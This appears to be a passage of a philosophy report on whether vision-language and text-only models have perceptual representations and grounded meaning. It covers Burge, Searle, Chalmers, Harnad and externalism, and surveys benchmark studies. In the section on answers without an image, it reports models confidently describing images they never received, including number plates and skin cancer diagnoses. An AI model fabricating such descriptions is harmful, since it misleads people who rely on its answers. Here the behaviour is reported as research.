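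Burge's example is a good objection to any theory that equates accuracy with usefulness on a given occasion, but Millikan's theory does not. On her theory, a beaver's warning splash is false if there is no danger, even when the dive benefits the beaver.

He also objects more generally that natural selection favours what a detector contributes to an animal's responses, not detection as such. Neander would deny this, since she thinks selection can favour a visual system for responding to particular features. They disagree about what biologists mean by a function, and examples of lucky mistakes do not settle that.

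### Objections to the constancy criterion

Adams and Maher doubt that constancy can make the difference between registering and representing. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body is too cold, and it can wrongly occur when the body is warm enough, but Burge does not count it as a representation. A constancy mechanism, unlike shivering, indicates something outside the body, and Adams and Maher ask why distance should matter. They also point out that a sphere has the same outline from every side, yet nobody thinks that people perceive cubes and only register spheres.

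Burge has a fairly good answer, which is that no single pattern of stimulation is present every time the state occurs, so psychologists have to mention the object's shape to say what those occasions have in common. This is also true of spheres, because a sphere's image still changes with distance and lighting.

Adams and Maher's other objection is that a system represents things in its own right only if it can change its own behaviour when it is inaccurate, and that constancy mechanisms by themselves cannot do this. A window cannot respond when someone says it should be shut, whereas a person who thinks "I should shut my mouth" can. This requirement seems too strict as a condition on perceiving, because it would exclude any animal whose visual system keeps making the same mistake. But it describes an important difference between vision-language models during training, when an algorithm changes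 their weights in response to errors, and the same models afterwards, when their weights usually stay fixed.

Ganson and colleagues argue that constancy can occur without underdetermination. When both eyes turn towards a nearby object, the angles between them are enough to calculate its distance by geometry. Burge treats this as a clear case of perception, although the visual system doesn't need assumptions to work out the distance. A fruit fly turns to follow movements in the scene, and its own turning makes the scene sweep across its eyes. It can use signals about its own movements to distinguish the two kinds of motion, which gives it a constancy of direction without any assumptions about what the world is probably like.

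Ganson and colleagues add that a constancy mechanism may not make a state's meaning relevant to explaining behaviour. A rat that has learned to follow white walls because they lead to food will stop when they no longer do. A bacterium will keep swimming towards warmth even if warmth comes to indicate something harmful. Some animals respond as rigidly as the bacterium to the states that a constancy mechanism produces, so they think we can explain the animals' behaviour without mentioning what those states mean.

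These objections make it doubtful that constancy marks a sharp boundary in nature, but constancy is still strong evidence that a state tracks something in the world and not just the input. Burge also requires perceptual states to have an evolved biological function, which would exclude every existing AI system. But if we also count functions acquired through training, we can ask whether a vision-language model has constancies.

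### Constancy in vision-language models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* by testing 155 models on a set of tests called ConstancyBench. Its 236 experiments mostly use photographs and videos, and they cover three kinds of constancy. Colour constancy is seeing a white wall as white in different lighting, size constancy is seeing a distant car as the same size as a nearby one, and shape constancy is seeing a round plate as round from an angle.

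On average, the models answered 72% of the questions about shape correctly, 59% of those about colour and 58% of those about size. Models with ten times as many weights tended to score about 12 percentage points higher overall and 13 points higher on size constancy, but model size accounted for only 28% of the variation between models. The weakest scored below 20% and the best above 90%.

The researchers name GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the best models, but both date from 2024, so the averages are weak evidence about current systems. The high scores are also hard to interpret. A model could answer that a plate is round because plates usually are. Sun and colleagues raise this problem themselves when they ask whether the models have "functional constancy" or only "correlational constancy", a by-product of training on so many images.

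Newer models have done badly on some other basic visual tests. *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions of 22 types, designed to depend as little as possible on language. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, while Gemini 3 Pro led by a wide margin. On a task that involved counting the blocks in a picture of a three-dimensional stack, the best model scored 20.5% and people scored 100%. This task is close to Burge's concern because it requires interpreting a flat image as three-dimensional.

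These results are from early 2026, and stronger models followed within months. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026) gives three of them, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stricter colour test. It asks models to name the colours of plain patches and calculates the reference answers from colour science. Unlike a banana, a patch has no usual colour, so a model cannot get the answer from general knowledge.

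A wrong answer on any of these tests can have two explanations. The model may not represent the property, because none of its states track it. Or it may have a state that tracks the property but base its answer on something else. People make the second kind of mistake too. Someone who says the neighbours' fridge is white without looking at it may be wrong, but not because of poor eyesight.

### Illusions that models may remember

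A model trained on text about the Müller-Lyer illusion can answer that the two lines with arrowheads are equal without comparing them. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this with a method called VI-Probe, using 27 classic illusions and 15 models. They changed the pictures by varying amounts so that the correct answer was reversed, for example by making the lines really differ in length. They also made control versions without the arrowheads or other features that cause the illusion. For each picture, they asked whether the two things were the same and, separately, whether they were different, and counted a model as correct only if it got both right.

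GPT-5 was correct on 91.7% of the original illusions and 4.5% of the changed ones. On the control pictures, its score fell from 96.6% to 52.2%. The researchers divide the drop on the illusions (87.3 points) by the drop on the controls (44.3 points) to get 1.97, and conclude that GPT-5's memory of the illusions overrode what was in the picture.

Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 67.9% to 27.6% on the illusions but fell almost as much on the controls, a ratio of 1.01. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the changed illusions (50.7%) than on the originals (45.5%).

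GPT-5's collapse is a failure to use the picture. It detected many of the same differences once the arrowheads were removed, so it must have had some internal state that tracked them. The control results are stronger evidence against the claim that these models represent length and size well. GPT-5 missed nearly half the differences in the controls, which had nothing to mislead it, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B was correct on only 10.7% of the changed controls. But a bias toward answering "the same" could explain part of these failures too.

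The researchers also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, this raised GPT-5's score on the changed pictures by 64 percentage points and lowered its score on the originals by 84. The researchers take the gain as a sign that GPT-5 can see the differences after all. But the correct answers for the changed pictures are the reverse of those for the originals. If the instruction had only made GPT-5 reverse its answers without looking more closely, its score on the changed pictures would still have risen and its score on the originals would still have fallen.

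People misjudge the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, but nobody takes this to show that they do not perceive them. Their judgments depend on the picture, since the lines look equal without the arrowheads, and a line made long enough looks longer whatever is at its ends. Like the viewer who mistakes a statue in the fog for a person, they have a visual system that works well in most conditions and fails predictably in others. GPT-5 gave the right answer about the original drawings, but its answer hardly changed when the lines did, so its right answer is weaker evidence of perceiving than the human mistake is.

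### Answers without an image

A simpler test of whether an answer comes from an image is to remove the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images but supplied none. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing images in detail and without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The fabrications included car number plates and skin cancer diagnoses.

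Four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on six widely used tests of visual understanding when they were given no images. A small text-only model, trained on questions from a chest X-ray test, outperformed the leading vision-language models on new questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions evidently contained many clues to the answers.

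High scores on such tests are therefore poor evidence that a model perceives anything. But the results do not show what happens inside a model when an image is present. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Mirage Probes* by asking two open models the same questions with and without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if it agreed with the answer given without it and had similar wording, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had said without the image that it could not tell. They then collected pairs of paraphrased questions about the same image where one answer was mirage-like and the other was not, and trained probes on the model's internal states to distinguish the two.

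Simple probes on the models' main internal vectors were right 57 to 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the wording of the answers was right 45 to 67% of the time. Probes that used the difference between a model's states with and without the image were right 71 to 97% of the time, but this is less impressive than it looks because the labels depended on what the model said without the image.

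Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirage-like answers have two causes. Sometimes a model ignores the image and answers from patterns in the text. At other times it may form an internal state like the one a real image with the expected contents would cause. They present this as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational. If they are right about the second cause, that would support perceptual representation in one respect. A state that stands for a tumour when there is none is a misrepresentation, and only a system that represents things can misrepresent them.

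There is also some evidence that training can correct the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training change that teaches models not to answer when the image is blank or is the wrong one. Most of the remaining mistakes involved right and wrong images that were hard to tell apart. This suggests that the models already had much of the information they needed but had not learned to base their answers on it.

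### Squares, squiggles and unused detail

Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, used pictures that no model could have memorised. He drew fifteen grids of 15 by 15 cells, filled between 24 and 94 cells in each, and made two versions of every grid. One version had a hash sign in each filled cell and a full stop in each empty one, and the other had plain black and white squares. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking had to copy out the grids. Both versions were images, so both went through the same image-processing stages.

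Levental scored the copies with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the filled cells and marks few others. With the text symbols, Claude scored 83%, ChatGPT 84% and Gemini 63%. With the squares, they scored 30%, 39% and 29%.

The models also got 66 to 73% of all cells right in the squares version, but a completely blank grid would have scored about 73%, because only about 27% of the cells were filled. Of the cells Claude marked as filled, 34.5% were correct, compared with about 27% expected from marking cells at random. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) also warns that the empty cells inflate accuracy, and that Levental used the companies' consumer chat interfaces, which give researchers less control.

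Of all these tests, this one gives the best reason to think that a representation is missing. The models could not answer from memory, and their instructions were explicit. On dense grids, Gemini produced rows of identical L-shapes unrelated to the picture. But when Levental wrote a small 1 in each black square and a 0 in each white one on three grids, Claude's score rose from about 35% to 80% and Gemini's from about 29% to 86%, although ChatGPT reached only 51%. Claude and Gemini can evidently keep track of where a cell is if there is a character in it. We can't tell from their answers whether the positions of plain squares are lost early on or remain inside the model without affecting what it writes.

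Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, used a different task and looked inside models to separate these possibilities. They marked one point in one picture and four in another, and asked the model which of the four matched the first. They then compared the model's answer with the answer they got by picking the point whose internal vectors were most similar to the original point's. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

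With familiar shapes such as stars, Qwen3-VL-8B was nearly perfect on both measures. With randomly generated squiggles, it answered 57% of the questions correctly, but its internal vectors gave the right match 86% of the time. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, the figures were 29% and 74%. Asking the larger model to think step by step lowered its accuracy to 38%, apparently because it relied on its own inaccurate descriptions of the squiggles.

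The models' results on unfamiliar faces come closer to a test of constancy. The pictures of each person differed in pose, lighting and surroundings, yet the internal vectors of Qwen3-VL-8B matched the right face 74% of the time, compared with 66% for its answers. These figures come from whichever layer did best, so they somewhat overstate the model's performance. Even so, a state that stays similar for one face while the pixels change a great deal partly meets Burge's standard for a perceptual state.

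In these tests the researchers, not the models, compared the vectors. But with further training on the matching task, the models learned to do it themselves. Teaching them made-up names for the squiggles also helped a lot. The failures on squiggles therefore mainly show a weakness in how the models use visual detail to answer. This is still a serious limitation for grounded understanding, which requires a model's states to guide its words. A robot whose vision system distinguishes two oddly shaped handles will not fetch the right cup if only differences it can name affect what it does.

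### The duck-rabbit inside a model

Researchers can use ambiguous pictures to study where in a model one interpretation prevails over another. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) studied LLaVA-1.6-7B, an open model in which an image encoder passes its vectors to a language model. The model described versions of the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck about 92% of the time.

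Agate broke the encoder's vectors into many simpler features and picked out 15 that were typical of ducks and 15 typical of rabbits. Both sets were active in all 12 versions of the duck-rabbit. The features for both interpretations were active in 50 of 69 ambiguous pictures of various kinds, or 72%. However, Agate counted the rabbit features as active if they exceeded their median level in ordinary pictures of ducks. Half of those duck pictures would pass that test too, so 72% is only moderately higher than unambiguous pictures would give. The 12 duck-rabbits are better evidence, although they are all versions of one drawing.

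Agate then strengthened the rabbit features in the encoder, and a third of the captions switched to rabbits. With drawings that can look like either a young or an old woman, the same method never made the model choose, although it usually could when asked directly which woman the drawing showed. The encoder seems to supply information for both interpretations, and the language model settles on one or neither.

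*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) found that the picture still limits what the language model can do. The researchers asked five models from the same family to list every animal in the duck-rabbit. The models nearly always named just one, as people do, but they named both when a duck and a rabbit appeared side by side. Rotating the drawing slightly or adding "It's Easter" to the question could change the answer from duck to rabbit. People's reports also shift around Easter. To check that the models were not just recalling a famous drawing, the researchers repeated the rotation test with 50 newly generated pictures. The answer reversed for 37 to 44 of them, depending on the model.

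Hints could influence which animal the models reported when the drawing could be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, but hints about rabbits had almost no effect when the picture showed only a duck. For ducks and rabbits, at least, these models' answers depended on the picture in a way that GPT-5's answers about the altered illusions did not.

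## Whether thought about the world needs senses or consciousness

The vision-language models that named a duck or a rabbit were responding to the picture, which is some reason to think that they have internal states about ducks and rabbits. Some philosophers would deny that they have such states, however good the evidence, because they think that only a conscious being can have states about anything. Others think that a being must have had senses to think about the world. That would be a problem for a model that receives only text, but less obviously for one with cameras. The two requirements are easy to confuse because people meet both, but a robot might have cameras and no experiences, and a conscious being might never have sensed anything.

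### Searle's Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. If someone asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although that was not in the story. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understood the stories.

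In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) replied with a thought experiment. He imagines being locked in a room with a rule book in English and batches of writing in Chinese, a language he does not know. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, identifying each one by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the symbols passed in are questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he does not understand any Chinese.

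Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, turned this into an argument with three premises.

1. Computer programs are formal, which means that they specify what to do with symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough, by itself, to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

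The thought experiment supports premise 3. Searle concludes only that running the right program is not enough by itself to produce a mind. His conclusion is often taken to be broader, but he thinks that brains are machines and that people might one day build other machines that think. He extends the argument to neural networks with a version in which a gym full of English speakers do the work of a network's nodes, and none of them understands Chinese.

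Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, Searle distinguishes two kinds. A printed sentence about hamburgers has derived intentionality, because it is about hamburgers only if someone interprets it that way. A person's thought about a hamburger has original intentionality, because it doesn't need anyone to interpret it. Searle thinks computers have only the derived kind, which exists "solely in the minds" of their programmers and users. Suppose the man in the room decides that the symbols stand for chess moves, while a woman at the window reads them as stock market predictions. In Searle's view, nothing about the symbols makes either reading wrong.

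### The systems reply and the robot reply

Many critics answer that the man is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

David Cole and Ned Block object that the man would not have become the system, and that there might instead be two minds in one head. If people asked in Chinese where he lived or what he had for breakfast, the answers would not be Searle's, because his memories and beliefs would play no part in producing them. This is a good reason not to treat Searle's ignorance as proof that nothing in the room understands. But it does not show that something does, and Searle is entitled to ask for evidence beyond the fluent replies.

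Other critics accept that the room lacks understanding but think that a robot could have it. A camera would connect some of the robot's symbols to things in the world, and arms would let it act on those things. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, so he only has more symbols to shuffle. He adds that these critics have already given up the claim that a program is enough for understanding.

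Accepting the robot reply does mean giving up the claim that symbol manipulation alone is enough for understanding, but this does not help Searle show that a particular machine lacks content. Jerry Fodor replied that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of connection between its symbols and the world. On Dretske's, Millikan's and Neander's theories, the content of a state depends on what it carries information about or was selected to do, and nothing inside the system has to know this. For example, the mechanism that shoots out a frog's tongue does not know what a fly is. So asking whether the man knows what the symbols mean is the wrong test for content.

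Chalmers makes a related point with a parody, which argues that recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The argument fails because following a recipe involves real flour and heat, just as running a program involves physical states with causes and effects. Those causes and effects also limit how the symbols can be reinterpreted. If a robot's state guides its hand to a cup, reading that state as a chess move would not explain why the hand reached the cup.

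The Chinese Room therefore refutes the view that a program is enough for content no matter what it is connected to, but it leaves open whether a trained network with the right connections has content. Searle later relied more on the claim that original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious, which needs a separate argument.

### Content that comes from experience

According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, content comes from conscious experience. Dretske's and Tye's theories conversely explain experience in terms of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions. On the strong version, every state with content has it by being an experience. The moderate version, which most defenders hold, also allows content that depends at least partly on experiences. The weak version is only that some states have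 content by being experiences, so it allows for content in a machine without experiences.

One argument for the theory uses a thought experiment about a brain in a vat, a physical duplicate of an ordinary person's brain. A computer gives it exactly the same stimulation that the person's brain receives. When the person believes that she is lying on a beach sipping a frappé, it seems that the brain in the vat believes this too, though it has never had any contact with a beach. If so, the belief cannot get its content from contact with things in the world. But the two have the same experiences, which could explain why their beliefs have the same content.

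Another argument concerns how definite thoughts are. Saul Kripke described an operation, "quus", that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has behaved exactly as if "plus" meant quus. A similar operation can be defined to fit any finite set of dispositions and differ from addition beyond it. Defenders of the theory say that the person still means addition, and that what it is like to think about addition determines this.

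The brain-in-a-vat argument is the better of the two. The argument from quus requires thoughts to have a phenomenal character of their own, beyond any accompanying words and images, and it is hard to find one. Robert Wilson reported thinking that George Bush was president with television pictures and sounds in his mind, taking a short break to doodle, and then having the same thought without any distinctive experience. Adam Pautz also worries that if all the physical facts leave it open whether someone means plus or quus but experience settles it, then experience must be something over and above the physical facts, which many philosophers will not accept.

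Kriegel (2013), in *Two Notions of Mental Representation*, draws a different lesson from the brain in the vat. Whenever the computer that stimulates the brain is in a certain state, S1, the brain has an experience like seeing an apple. Philosophers disagree about whether the experience represents an apple or S1. Kriegel calls this a silly question, because the experience represents both, in different senses. It tracks S1, which he calls objective representation, and it presents an apple to the subject, which he calls subjective representation.

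Tracking and presenting can each occur without the other. The rings in a tree trunk track its age but present nothing to the tree. A disembodied soul alone in empty space could by chance have a stream of experiences just like yours, which would present apples and bananas while tracking nothing. Kriegel thinks that causal theories and teleosemantics are promising accounts of objective representation but do not suit the subjective kind. Their defenders must show that the subjective kind does not exist, which he finds implausible, explain it in terms of tracking, or add a separate theory of it.

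The distinction helps us think about machines, but treating tree rings as objective representations sets the standard too low. Tree rings have no function of indicating a tree's age, so they cannot misrepresent it. A thermometer can be wrong, and so can a state that training has selected to mark wolves. Such a state is therefore a much better candidate for a representation than a tree ring, even if it presents nothing to anyone.

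### Unconscious content in people and in science

Masked priming suggests, as Berger noted, that people can represent things unconsciously. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* explains that this inference needs two results. The hidden stimulus, or prime, must affect a response, such as how quickly people judge a visible target, and a separate test must indicate that they were unaware of the prime. Such experiments have reported unconscious processing of colour, the orientation of faces and the meanings of words.

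It is hard to show that people were unaware. *New methods, old questions* describes an early experiment in which people compared two pressures on a finger. They did better than chance even when they reported no awareness of a difference. Researchers who trust such reports count this as unconscious perception. Others treat any success above chance as a sign of awareness, so for them no result of this sort could show unconscious perception.

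Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, tested whether people's reports of not seeing a prime are misleading. Primes that people rated as invisible affected their responses only when they responded quickly, whereas primes they consciously saw affected responses at all speeds. If people had faintly seen the "invisible" primes, we would expect those primes to have a weaker effect at all speeds. The result is good evidence that some perception is unconscious, as blindsight also suggests.

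But everyone in these experiments was conscious, so the experiments cannot show that a system with no experiences could represent anything. Defenders of the moderate version can still hold that the content of unconscious states depends on consciousness. Searle holds that an unconscious state has content if it is a disposition to produce conscious states. Terence Horgan and John Tienson hold that an unconscious state can get its content from its relations to a person's experiences.

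Scientists' success in using content to explain behavior is a stronger reason to think that content doesn't require consciousness. The scientific explanations that Neander draws on do not mention what a toad experiences when it hunts, and they would not need to change if toads turned out not to be conscious. Martin Davies accordingly suggests that Searle may be right about one kind of intentionality while cognitive scientists rely on another.

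Scientists rely on representational content to explain how a toad hunts. Searle would say that when people speak of representations in the toad's brain, they are extending their own intentionality to it, as they do when they say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. This comparison is unconvincing because we can explain the door, like Burge's thermostat, without mentioning content.

Consciousness may not be enough for content either. The man in the Chinese Room is conscious, but the symbols mean nothing to him. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, uses a case about copying hieroglyphs to argue that a language model would not gain intrinsic meaning just by becoming conscious.

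Another dispute is whether a model's words could mean something even if the model had no mental states. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Jumbly Grindrod thinks they could, based on Millikan's theory, because a model produces words by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) disagrees, arguing that words have meaning only if their user has at least implicit intentions and that language models lack these.

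### Avicenna's floating man and the pure thinker

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, examines a simple argument about the senses.

1. Language models lack senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Premise 2 has a long history. Thomas Aquinas wrote that there is nothing in the intellect that was not previously in the senses, and David Hume held that all simple ideas derive from impressions. But Aquinas meant this only for humans, since he believed angels think without senses. A premise about machines has to cover every possible thinker. In Chalmers's version of the premise, thinking requires having had the capacity to sense, which allows for people who go on thinking after they lose their senses.

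In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a man who is created fully formed, floating in the air. His eyes are covered, no current of air touches him, and his limbs are spread apart so that he cannot feel them. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he existed, though not that he had limbs. The floating man has senses but thinks without using them, so Chalmers imagines a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense or even form mental images. It might be an AI system with no inputs that works out that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

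We can apparently conceive of a being that thinks without senses, without contradiction, and Chalmers takes this as a reason to think such a being is possible unless something defeats the inference. He considers whether it might be defeated because all concepts consist partly of sensory representations, or because all thought depends on relations to the environment or on having a body. He thinks there is good evidence that each of these claims holds for some thought, but not that any holds for all thought. For example, the concept of red plausibly involves sensory representation, but the concept of two does not. Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who traces human concepts to the senses, allows that AI systems might have concepts of another kind.

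Chalmers's pure thinkers are conscious, although he notes that they need not be if a being without consciousness can think. His argument is therefore only about senses. A defender of phenomenal intentionality could accept it and still deny that any existing machine thinks.

### Number, cause, red and water

The case for a pure thinker is strongest for numbers, because a symbol stands for two largely because of its place among the other symbols, for example as the result of adding one to one. Searle might object that the thinker's symbols could equally stand for chess moves. But anything that kept all these relations would have the structure of the numbers, and it is not clear that there is more to numbers than that. Kripke's quus remains a difficulty, but it is equally a difficulty for people with senses.

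Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could also have the concept of a cause. If so, it could wonder whether something outside it was causing its thoughts, and its thinking would not be confined to itself or to mathematics. Whether it could have this concept is less certain than whether it could have concepts of numbers, because a causal relation is more than a position in a structure. A pure thinker that could observe its own thoughts would at least have examples of causation, since one thought often leads to another.

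A pure thinker could not fully grasp red. Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. A pure thinker could know that red is more similar to orange than to green without knowing what red looks like.

A pure thinker cannot have the concept of water either, but for a different reason. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid people call "water" seems just like ours but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. People there who say "water" refer to XYZ, even if everything in their heads is the same as in ours. To have the concept of water, a thinker therefore needs a connection to water itself. A pure thinker could at best think of water by description, as the stuff with certain characteristics.

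The connection can come through language instead of the senses. Chalmers next imagines a "pure thinker/talker", which can also receive and produce language but has no other input. He thinks that it could pick up the word "water" from people who have dealt with water, and so refer to water as they do. Language would not supply what its concept of red lacks, which is an experience rather than a connection. It could not use "that cup" for a cup in view, but it could borrow the phrase from a speaker who sees one.

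### Text-only models and models with cameras

Whether a text-only model has senses depends on the definition. Chalmers counts something as sensing if it involves input from outside, sensory experience or picture-like representation, so even text qualifies, as input from outside. Most people who think that thought requires senses mean something more like sight.

| Does content need consciousness? | Does it need senses? | Text-only model | Model with cameras |
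|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Can have content, but probably no full concept of red | Can have content |
| No | Yes | Cannot have content, unless text counts as a sense | Can have content |
| Yes | No | Can have content only if conscious | Can have content only if conscious |
| Yes | Yes | Cannot have content even if conscious, unless text counts as a sense | Can have content only if conscious |

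"Can" means only that neither requirement excludes the model. The model would still need whatever else gives a state content, such as a function acquired in training. Teleosemantics belongs in the rows for theories that do not require consciousness. Dretske thought that most machines lacked the right history for beliefs, but his theory seems to allow beliefs in a system that gets that history by learning. Searle's theory and Horgan and Tienson's belong in the rows for theories that do require consciousness. Kriegel's belongs in both sets of rows, since he would allow a machine without experiences to represent objectively but not subjectively. He also thinks that a state without phenomenal character can get content from how an ideal interpreter would understand it, though the machine's content would then be derived.

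Scientific evidence favours the views on which consciousness is not necessary, at least for the kind of content that grounded understanding requires. In a 2023 debate, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers distinguished behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding. Grounded understanding, as this report uses the term, requires more than the behaviour but does not require the experience.

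Adding a camera to a text-only model may change less than it seems to. Both kinds of model process sequences of numbers, and software could write out an image file as text and give it to a model without a camera. Chalmers finds it puzzling that such a small difference should decide whether a model has sensory concepts. Perhaps neither model can have them, perhaps both can, or perhaps only the model with a camera can, because images and text play different roles inside it. He leans towards the view that both can, since text-only models handle written-out images so well.

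The squiggle experiments give some support to the idea that images and text play different roles, since the models' internal vectors contained visual detail that the models often failed to use in their answers.

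## Whether words can be tied to things through text alone

A text-only model cannot see a cup, but it is trained on a great deal of writing by people who can. Whether that writing is enough to connect the model's words to cups is a new version of an older question about computers. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that manipulates them, not only to the people who interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem.

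### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition the learner looks up leads only to more characters to look up, which Harnad compared to a merry-go-round. He pointed out that the people who deciphered ancient languages from texts already spoke a language and knew a good deal about the world.

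His solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. A system would need "iconic" representations, which preserve the shape that an object projects onto a sense organ, and "categorical" ones, which keep only the features that help tell, for example, horses from other animals. Not every word would need its own sensory connection. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and recognise the first zebra they see.

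Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), object that tying symbols to sensory representations only connects one representation to another. If the symbol for horses gets its meaning from a sensory representation, something still has to make the sensory representation about horses. Harnad could reasonably answer that the system acquired that representation by learning to sort real horses from other things. But then the history of learning is what makes the representation about horses, which leaves open whether such a history has to involve senses.

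Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. The octopus has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut, so its replies seem to have meaning only for the castaways.

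The argument behind the story has three premises.

1. A language model learns only from linguistic form, such as marks, sounds or bytes.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. Nothing can learn this relation from form alone.
4. So a language model does not learn meaning.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. Bender and Koller's prediction has not held up, but their argument does not depend on it, because the octopus's fluent replies could still be meaningless.

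The second premise combines two requirements for meaning: an intention to communicate and a relation to the things words refer to, such as coconuts. A model with a camera might lack intentions too, so if the first requirement is the important one, learning from text is not the problem with language models. The second requirement supports the argument only if everyone who uses a word must have learned its relation to the thing it refers to, which many philosophers of language deny.

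### Words with a history

Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. All he knew about either was that it was a common deciduous tree, yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, not beeches. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some people can tell the trees apart and everyone else relies on them. Semantic externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on such facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam's Twin Earth, where "water" refers to a different liquid, supports the same view.

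Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Parents name a baby, others pick up the name from them, and it spreads from one speaker to the next. People today can refer to Napoleon, even if most of what they believe about him is false, because a chain of this kind links their use of the name to his naming.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied these ideas to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). In one of their examples, Luke reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats the sentence. It is false, since Kurt Gödel proved this, and it is all Luke has ever heard about Peano. Still, Luke has said something false about Peano, so he has referred to him. The strings a language model learns from also have histories that connect them to Peano, elms and water, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's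 words to refer.

The first premise of the octopus argument requires the training text to be mere form, and the externalist argument denies that it is. The externalist argument also applies to the octopus, because the castaways used the signal for "coconut" to refer to coconuts, and the octopus picked up the signal from them. Externalism also helps explain fabricated output. If a model outputs the sentence "Peano was born in Paris", the sentence is false because Peano was born elsewhere, and it can be false for that reason only if the name in the output refers to him.

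### Whether a model can continue a human practice

A word's history cannot be enough by itself. A program that picks words at random from a list might happen to print Luke's sentence, and each word would have the usual history, but it is hard to believe the program has said anything about Peano. Something else must distinguish continuing to use a name from merely reproducing it.

Kripke thought that a name keeps its reference when it is passed on only if the person receiving it "intend[s] when he learns it to use it with the same reference" (quoted in Ostertag 2025, *Language Models and Externalism*). He needed this condition because people sometimes reuse names. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark got the name from other people but isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that models might have suitable intentions, but they leave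 the question open and hope not to need an answer. Others argue that even human speakers don't need to defer to their community.

Ostertag also argues that a word's history does not explain its reference. Paresis, a form of paralysis, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about one in ten of them. If John had untreated syphilis and José did not, this explains why only John got paresis. It does not explain why John got it when another untreated patient did not. Similarly, the history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O and not to Putnam's imaginary liquid, which nobody on Earth has come across. But it does not explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was also present whenever people used the word for water.

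An externalist might appeal to chemists, who could reserve the word "water" for pure samples of H₂O. Ostertag answers that ordinary speakers would then have to defer to exactly the right uses, which seems to require the beliefs and abilities that this kind of externalism was meant to avoid. Chemists' own use also varies. A chemist who wants warm water to heat a flask will accept almost any, but one studying isotopes will not.

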